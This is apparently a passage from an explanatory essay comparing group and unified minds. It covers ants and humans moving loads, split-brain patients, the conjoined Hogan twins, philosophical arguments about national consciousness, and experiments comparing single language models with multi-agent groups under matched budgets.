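Dreyer and colleagues reproduced the ants' behaviour in a computer model with simple rules. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. When many ants follow these rules, a few newcomers can't easily turn the load. It slides along a wall until it reaches an opening, whereas a small group's load wanders and gets stuck. The movement of a large group's load preserves information about earlier pulls that no ant has to remember. The researchers call this the group's short-term memory.

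The large groups of ants therefore did something single ants almost never managed. This supports the defender of ant colonies in *AI Challenge Ants*, but it doesn't show that the ants did as well as a single controller that had all their observations and could have planned the whole series of turns.

People who worked alone could plan in this way, but groups that couldn't talk lost much of that advantage. Sensors in the handles showed that the first few people to pull effectively voted on a direction, and the others quickly joined in. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people pulled in the direction they expected others to choose, even if they thought another was better. This is a sensible way to agree without talking, like the convention by which one ant enters a tunnel first, but in this puzzle the obvious choice was usually wrong.

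Groups that could talk often discussed the puzzle for tens of seconds before moving, and members could argue for less obvious moves. These groups needed somewhat fewer attempts than individuals but took longer. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* puts their performance at about the level of their average member and below that of their best. The groups don't seem to have been good at recognising who understood the puzzle and following that person.

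Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, points out that the ants in a colony are sisters with common interests. But the human volunteers also shared an aim, so a shared aim can't be enough to make a group act well. Differences in what each person could see may have mattered as well as communication, because people standing around a large load can't all see the same parts of the maze. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

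### Brains with the connection cut

A human brain might act as two agents after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a band of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes do this to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. The patients then behave almost normally. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, their IQ doesn't change, and they report no obvious change in how they perceive the world.

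Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed in the 1960s that careful tests give a different impression. When a person looks straight ahead, the left side of their view goes to the right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand. The right side goes to the left hemisphere, which mainly controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. When a picture of a key flashed on the left, a patient would typically say they had seen nothing, but could pick out a key from a set of objects with their left hand. Many people concluded that each hemisphere had gained its own consciousness, as the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) recounts.

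In these tests the hemispheres are like the ants Left and Right, because each hand's response depends on only one side of the view. This separation rarely shows in daily life, because the eyes move constantly and both hemispheres soon receive much the same information. The hemispheres also share a body, so each can observe what the other has done.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this picture in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. Neither patient could compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field, which fits the older findings. But both could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and often where and what it was, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. Oxford University Press (2017) summarises the researchers' interpretation as conscious unity with split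 perception. On this view, one agent sees the whole scene and controls the whole body, but can't combine information from the two sides.

Gazzaniga and others replied that the hemispheres might instead be signalling to each other through the body, which they call cross-cueing. Gazzaniga had seen this decades earlier in a patient who had to name the colour of a light, either red or green, that only the right hemisphere could see. The left hemisphere, which did the talking, had to guess. When the right hemisphere heard a wrong guess, it made the patient frown. The patient then corrected the answer, since the frown carried one bit of information, enough to choose between two colours.

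Cross-cueing could explain why patients can report simple facts about either side but can't compare detailed pictures, since comparing them would take many more bits. Pinto and colleagues didn't accept this explanation. Other routes are possible too, because deeper parts of the brain still connect the hemispheres, and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side.

In a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), researchers from both camps agreed that the operation breaks up many processes, from perception to attention, while others, such as the control of action, seem to remain unified. They also agreed that the evidence couldn't settle whether a patient has one consciousness or two. Pinto has continued to defend unity, arguing with Villa and colleagues in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that automatic processes are split but conscious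 ones are not.

Pinto's patients don't behave like a single controller when they have to compare the two pictures, even if each patient is a single conscious person. A controller that received both pictures could tell whether they match, but neither hemisphere can tell by itself, just as the ants that each saw one coin couldn't.

### A centimetre of fibres

More recent patients have let researchers study how much connection a unified brain needs. In *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients who had a complete cut with one who kept the splenium, a small part at the back of the corpus callosum. The surgeon had planned a complete cut for that patient too. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that the surgeon stopped about a centimetre short because an artery was becoming congested. The whole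 corpus callosum is roughly ten centimetres long.

The researchers tested the patients between one and six years after surgery. The three with a complete cut did well when the hemisphere that received the picture also controlled the response, and poorly when the other hemisphere controlled it. Bekir and colleagues found no sign that these patients could respond equally well with either hand, whereas Pinto's patients could. The patient with the remaining fibres showed no split in any of the tests.

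Brain scans gave a similar result. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), by Tyler Santander and colleagues, argues that a small share of the fibres can keep the hemispheres fully integrated. Lukas Volz, who worked on both studies, reports that a complete cut severely disrupted the usual links in activity between the hemispheres, while less than a centimetre of intact splenium preserved them. This conflicts with the older view that each part of the corpus callosum serves its own functions, since on that view the patient should have lost the functions of the missing parts.

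One patient can show that a centimetre of fibres may be enough, but not that it usually is. The remaining fibres may also have taken on new functions in the years after the operation. The disagreement with Pinto's results is harder to interpret because it involves only two patients on one side and three on the other, and they may differ in their remaining connections, how long they have had to adapt, and the tests they took.

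The results fit the view in *AI Challenge Ants* that a group and a unified mind differ only in degree, but they suggest that unity doesn't decline evenly as fibres are removed. Removing most of the fibres caused no measurable loss of unity, while removing the last few made a large difference. Agents who need to exchange only a small amount of information would show the same pattern.

### Twins who share part of a brain

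Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are the opposite case. Their heads are joined, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that pass most sensory signals on to the cortex. Doctors judged that separating the twins would be too dangerous.

Journalists and the twins' family have described many signs that signals cross the bridge. One girl, with her eyes covered, could name a toy that only her sister could see. Susan Dominus described another example in a 2011 *New York Times Magazine* article. When Krista ate ketchup, which Tatiana dislikes, Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue, though she had none in her mouth. A Canadian television documentary later reported that each twin can also move some of the other's limbs.

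Most of these observations were made at home, with few controls. The twins are always together, so one might learn to read the other's small movements, as the hemispheres may do in cross-cueing. But their anatomy makes a direct route between their brains plausible.

Krista and Tatiana have different tastes, speak for themselves, and sometimes quarrel, so they don't act as a single controller. The reaction to the ketchup suggests that the same signal can lead them to opposite responses, as it might any two agents with different preferences. They still share far more than two people can by talking.

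How many minds there are in these cases depends on what one counts:

| Case | By behaviour | By information flow | By experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cut | One in daily life, two in many tests | Two main streams with some links | Disputed |
| About a centimetre of fibres left | One | One, as far as the tests show | No evidence of more than one |
| The Hogan twins | Two, with some shared control of the body | Two streams that partly overlap | Two by their own reports, perhaps with some experiences in common |

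Counting minds by behaviour depends on the test. A test that gives both hemispheres the same information can't reveal a split. Similarly, a task can't reveal what the ants in a colony don't know unless success depends on that knowledge. Counting minds by information flow requires deciding how much information two streams must exchange to count as one. Both methods can give results between one mind and many, and researchers can measure these intermediate cases.

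Experiences are harder to count because people's reports of them are limited evidence. A split-brain patient's spoken reports come mainly from the left hemisphere, so the patient saying "I feel like one person" is weak evidence about the right hemisphere. The twins can each report a taste, but their reports can't show whether they share one experience or have two similar ones.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that split-brain patients don't have any whole number of minds. Their behavior in daily life is too well integrated for them to have two, but in the laboratory they seem too divided to have just one. He thought this casts doubt on the ordinary idea of a single mind, even for people whose brains are intact. However, one and a half streams of experience are hard to imagine, and philosophers who find them impossible to imagine tend to conclude that the number must be definite,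 even if nobody can find out what it is.

### Nations as minds

All of these cases involve brains made of ordinary neurons, so none of them tests whether acting as one mind is enough to be one. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block proposed a thought experiment that replaces neurons with people. He imagined that the billion people of China agree to operate an artificial body for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and follows simple instructions about which signals to send in response to those they receive. Together they connect what the body senses to what it does in the same way a human mind would.

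Block was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for instance, would be the state that injury tends to cause and that leads to crying out and avoiding further harm. If the nation has a state with this role, functionalism implies that the nation itself is in pain, apart from anything its citizens feel. Block saw good reason to doubt that the nation would feel anything.

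One reply is that such a nation would be too slow. If a neuron responds in a thousandth of a second and a citizen takes a second, the body would need almost 17 hours to do what a person does in a minute. The nation couldn't simulate a person in real time, but it isn't obvious why a slow mind should feel less than a fast one.

Another reply is that we doubt the nation is conscious because we are looking at its parts. A single neuron doesn't feel pain either, and someone who inspected a brain cell by cell would find nothing that looked like an experience. Block answered that we know brains have experiences because we have brains ourselves, and that we have no comparable evidence about nations. His argument is therefore about the burden of proof, and it gives a reason to doubt that the nation is conscious but doesn't prove that it isn't.

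Eric Schwitzgebel's 2015 paper *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* uses "materialism" to mean the view that everything, including the mind, consists of matter. His argument starts with imaginary aliens. Some have brains distributed among detached limbs that exchange signals by light. Others look like woolly mammoths but have millions of insects, none of them intelligent, instead of neurons. If these creatures talked, made plans and built cities, he thinks most materialists would accept that they were conscious. Those materialists would then have to agree that a conscious being can have parts that are far apart or are themselves animals.

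He then asks what the United States lacks. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country responds to threats, regulates what crosses its borders, and keeps records of its own condition. If such features make the aliens conscious, they should make the United States conscious too. Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that the country is conscious. A reader could instead reject materialism or find a relevant difference he missed.

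Block's nation and the United States differ in at least one large way. Block stipulates that his nation reproduces everything a human mind does. The United States reproduces no particular mind, and its citizens have their own aims and observations, so it is far from a single controller. Someone could think that only Block's nation is conscious, because only an exact copy of a mind's organisation is sure to have what a mind has. But this doesn't explain why the imaginary aliens, whose organisation might be very different from ours, should count as conscious.

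Some philosophers and scientists avoid both conclusions by adopting a rule that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. Hilary Putnam proposed such a rule in the 1960s. Block himself objected to it with a story about tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like the particles in ordinary matter. If you ate food made of these ships for long enough, they would make up your whole body. Your brain would work as before, and Block saw no reason to think you would stop being conscious.

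Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory assigns every system a number for how strongly its parts work as a whole. Under the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest number is conscious. Tononi says a person has a higher number than a country, so Americans are conscious and the United States isn't. Schwitzgebel objects that this makes a person's consciousness depend on what happens outside that person. If the citizens of a country became so closely connected that the country's number rose above theirs, they would all lose consciousness, even if they went on talking and working exactly as before.

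## Experiments with language models

A given language model's output depends only on its context and, usually, on some random numbers. A programmer can create several agents by running the same model on several contexts and letting each run see only its own. Each context then serves as that agent's observations. Researchers can change how they divide information among the agents while keeping the agents' abilities the same, which is hard to do with ants or people.

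### One model playing two people

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared one model writing a whole conversation with two copies of the model talking to each other. The characters had private goals. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100 and the buyer hopes to pay $80. The researchers produced the conversations in three ways:

- One run of the model received both characters' goals and secrets and wrote both parts.
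- Two copies each played one character and knew only that character's goals and secrets.
- Two copies each played one character but could also read the other's goals and secrets.

They generated 450 conversations in each way with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, and had GPT-4 score how well the characters reached their goals. The characters did significantly better when one run wrote both parts than when two copies kept their information private. People also found the conversations written by one run more natural.

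Copies did better when they could read each other's goals. With the same information as the single writer, they did about as well when two characters had to find a mutual friend, but significantly worse when the characters bargained over a price. The single writer always brought the characters to a deal, while separate copies tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

The single writer got results that two separate agents didn't, so it wasn't simulating them. This resembles the curse of knowledge in people. But the writer was asked to produce a conversation, not to predict what two separate copies would say, so the experiment leaves open whether it could have set the private goals aside. The models are also old (GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Mixtral from 2023), and newer ones may be better at playing someone who knows less than they do.

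With any model, a program that has both characters' goals can avoid the problem by copying the two agents as the controller copied Left and Right. It runs the model once per turn and gives the model only the speaker's goals and the conversation so far.

### Groups with the reasoning budget of one agent

Tran and Kiela, who proved that one model with the full context can match a group that works from messages, also tested real models. They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require finding several facts in sequence. For example, a question might ask for the population of the town where a certain book's author was born.

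Each system had a limit on its thinking tokens. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and thinking tokens are the ones it uses for reasoning before it answers. A group had to divide the same allowance among its members. Tran and Kiela tried five kinds of group:

- In a sequence, a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker builds on the last one's result.
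- With parallel subtasks, workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- With roles, two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- In a debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In an ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across both sets of questions and four models from 2025 (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

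| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

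A budget of 100 tokens is too small for any system to reason usefully, so the groups' lead at that budget means little. From 500 tokens on, one agent had the best average, although three kinds of group nearly matched it at the highest budgets. Some groups also did better in particular cases. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 per cent and one agent 41.9. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question for longer raised its score to 45.5.

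Systems with similar scores may still give different answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the sequence were both right on 265 MuSiQue questions and both wrong on 714. The single agent alone was right on 124 and the sequence alone on 72, so neither system simulated the other. The sequence covered about twice as many names and places, which sometimes turned up the answer and sometimes led it away from the question.

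Tran and Kiela's proof assumes that a model makes full use of its context. To see what happens when it can't, they replaced some of the context with random tokens and tested Qwen3-30B again. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens, but the sequence of agents was clearly ahead at 70 per cent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, both systems did worse, but the single agent stayed ahead.

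Many earlier experiments gave groups more computation than the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. Five of them compared groups with a single answer and with several independent answers from one model, usually combined by a vote. The groups beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than the combined answers.

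In one of the nine studies, by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average across 14 combinations of models and tests. A debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, but a vote among their first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so debating made the group less accurate. Six of the nine studies set out to check claims about groups sceptically, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges, so they don't show how often groups help in general.

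### A ledger that outgrows its reader

Anchan and Sen used invented error rates in their example of an agent reconciling a ledger, but they also measured real ones with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and the model has to update the balance after every transaction. Some transactions refer to earlier ones. For instance, a reversal cancels an earlier deposit or withdrawal but identifies it only by number, so the model has to find the amount.

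One system kept the whole ledger in a single growing context, while the other started a fresh agent every five transactions. Each agent left the next a note with the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked through the same 100 ledgers of each length, and the table shows how often they got the final balance exactly right.

| Transactions | One growing context | A fresh agent every five transactions |
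|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen attribute the difference to errors caused by long contexts and by handoffs between agents. The single agent got 2.7 per cent of transactions wrong while its context was shorter than 2,000 tokens, and 71 per cent once it was longer than 36,000. Handoffs can cause errors when a note leaves out something the next agent needs. The researchers estimated that each handoff did about as much harm as a 3.5 per cent chance of failure, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

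To compare the two costs, they measure each as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that costs at different steps add up. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the context, and each token in the context adds λ to the cost of a step. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, it starts from a note of s tokens, and each handoff costs h. At step t, the single agent has k(t − 1) tokens of earlier material where the fresh agent has s, so its extra cost is λ(k(t − 1) − s). Over L steps, the fresh agents save

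(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

in total. This is positive when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With the invented values k = 400, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so fresh agents do better when the task has 22 or more steps. With fewer steps, the single agent's context is too short for the benefit of starting fresh to outweigh the drawbacks of the handoffs.

The real error rates didn't rise in a straight line, so Anchan and Sen used their measurements instead of this formula. They measured how much a long context increased errors from the single agent's runs, and how much a handoff increased them from separate short runs. From these they calculated that fresh five-step agents should start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. Their shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, so the experiment confirmed which system does better beyond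 the predicted crossover but didn't test the crossover itself.

The two systems had the same allowance for each step but not the same total. With 20 transactions, the fresh agents generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly because of the notes. With 100, the totals were about equal, because the single agent reasoned for longer as its context grew. The single agent also had to reread the ledger at every step, so it processed about 2 million tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the fresh agents.

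A long context doesn't harm every ability equally. In another test of the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before short arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic error rate rose only from 5.5 per cent without the prose to 6.0 per cent with the most prose. But in about a quarter of its responses, the model left out the answer line it had been told to include, which it had never done without the prose. Most of those responses contained the right number, but a program that looked for the answer line would have counted them as failures.

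### Fresh contexts without more minds

The better system in the ledger experiment needs only one mind. A single program can run the language model on five transactions, save a note, clear the context and continue. Anchan and Sen point out that in their model, an agent that resets its own context counts as a divided system, and that "the second agent is incidental".

For the longest ledgers, the system could therefore be described as 20 separate agents or as one controller that cleared its context 19 times. Both descriptions fit, as they did for the ants whose moves depended on dice. The program receives every transaction and issues every instruction, so it is a single controller in the same sense as a bot in Ants. The experiment compares two ways for such a program to divide its information, not one mind with several.

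The ledger results therefore don't contradict lavalamp's claim that a unified mind can always simulate separate agents. The single growing context did worse than the fresh agents because it showed the model everything at every step. A controller that can choose what to look at could have done the same work as the fresh agents in the same way. Similarly, when one agent beats a group, the reason may only be that the group divided its information badly.

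### Which tasks are worth dividing

Whether dividing work among agents helps depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

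A single agent succeeded on financial research tasks 34.9 per cent of the time on average, and a group with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time. The group's members could search different sources at once, while the single agent went through them one by one and searched less widely. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, and the groups 17.0 to 34.6 per cent. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order, such as looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting. In one group, the coordinator had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left fewer tokens for the actual work.

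Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since their statistical model accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six programs that automatically design groups of agents. They compared these groups with a majority vote among five answers from one model, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2024 and 2025. The vote usually did better, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some groups clearly improved the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

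They then created a task that suits a group. The agents get long tables of share prices and have to work out on which dates each of several investors could have reached a certain profit or loss, and which investor got there first or last. GPT-5 was right 57.0 per cent of the time with the vote, and the automatically designed groups improved on this by at most 6 percentage points. But the researchers' own division of labour raised the score to 96.5 per cent at a similar cost. One agent works out the structure of the question, and others look up the prices and do the calculations for each investor separately.

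GPT-5 therefore gained almost 40 points from dividing the task among agents, even though it was already above the 45 per cent mark. Part of the gain may not come from division, because an ordinary computer program directed the agents and made the final comparison between investors. The model also has to be good enough to do each part. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1 to 36.1 per cent, but GPT-4o hardly improved because it kept making mistakes when looking up prices and calculating.

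The results of these experiments are hard to combine because the studies did not equalise resources in the same way. Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens, Kim and colleagues limited the number of rounds of reasoning and action, and Jwalapuram and colleagues reported costs without equalising them. For long conversations, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) proposes a single budget for all the tokens that a system's agents generate.

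### What agents leave out

Groups have more to gain when their members start with different information, but the members must then share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five agents choose among four candidates. All five see the same four facts, which favour a wrong candidate. Another six facts favour the right one, and each agent sees two of them. The group therefore has distributed knowledge of the right answer. The agents can exchange messages over three rounds.

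| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Five agents who receive messages about a different question | 24.8% |
| Five agents who debate | 18.2% |

The agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. By Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, a team whose members tell one another everything can match a single controller. These agents were free to do so, but all five mentioned all of their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. Most of them initially favoured the wrong candidate. When all five favoured that candidate, an agent changed its answer in the next round only 4.4 per cent of the time. Agents that received irrelevant messages did slightly better than those that really debated, but used about 50 per cent more tokens.

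Such a failure can occur because the kind of message used can't carry the necessary information, the agents send the wrong information, or the receiver misuses what it receives. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, designed tasks that distinguish these causes. They mainly used two models from the more recent Qwen3.5 family, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

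In the first task, one agent knows what a customer ordered, another knows a product's specifications, and they have to decide whether the product matches the order. When the agents exchanged only their probabilities of a match, the best way of combining them gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. The model was right in all 60 when the agents exchanged the facts themselves. Both Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities correctly, so the 16 errors came entirely from exchanging probabilities instead of facts. The two ants who each saw one coin and could only repeat "1/2" had the same problem.

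Probabilities are sometimes enough. In another task, three agents each read a separate, unreliable sensor on the same machine. The sensors' errors were independent given the machine's state, so the agents' probabilities could be used to calculate exactly what all the readings together implied.

A third task tested whether agents send the right facts. One agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no answer for each of up to 64 error codes, and another has the code that came up. Without the code, the first agent may have to send all 64 answers, which takes 64 bits, but if the second agent sends the code first, the exchange takes only 6 bits for the question and 1 for the reply. When the agents could send at most 64 tokens, both Qwen models were right in all 100 cases if the second agent asked first, and in 74 if the first agent instead sent as many entries as would fit.

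Asking first no longer helped when Chu and Shen used a compact encoding that fitted the whole manual within the limit. Asking also helps only if the agent's question includes the necessary details. Gemma, a model from a different family, left the error code out of its question in 32 of 50 cases and did no better by asking than by receiving whatever entries would fit.

With a manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received the complete table in the compact code but answered 3 of 25 cases incorrectly. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen let it reason for longer, so it had lacked computation rather than information. The large number that only one of two agents could factor was a more extreme example of the same problem.

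### Copies that make the same mistakes

When all the agents receive the same question and the same facts, their main advantage is that they may make different mistakes, but copies of one model often make the same ones. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined one of the automatically designed systems, which is meant to benefit from a variety of agents. Its agents agreed immediately in about 70 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and in more than 90 per cent with GPT-5. They did slightly better when they all had the same general role (54.4 per cent) than when they had different expert roles (53.4 per cent).

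Anchan and Sen describe the effect of shared mistakes with a simple model. Each copy is wrong with probability ε. With probability ρ all the copies give the same result, right or wrong, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. A majority vote is then wrong with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ)M

where M is the probability that most of the copies would be wrong if they were independent. Suppose each copy is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Five independent copies would be outvoted by their own mistakes only 5.8 per cent of the time. If ρ is 0.3, this rises to about 10 per cent, and adding more copies can never bring it below ρε, or 6 per cent. Averages of people's guesses have the same kind of limit.

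This limit also determines whether extra computation is better spent on more copies or on letting one agent reason for longer. One agent's error rate may also stop falling, however long it reasons. With enough computation, voting is better if the copies' shared mistakes are rarer than the mistakes one agent still makes after long reasoning.

Debate can make copies even more alike. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice questions and hid no facts from them. After a debate, all five gave the same wrong answer to 16.4 per cent of the questions. When the same model answered five times independently, this happened for only 2.4 per cent. Someone who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore have been misled far more often after a debate.

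In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The correlation between the agents' errors fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Agents that make different mistakes vote more accurately only if enough of them are right when the others are wrong.
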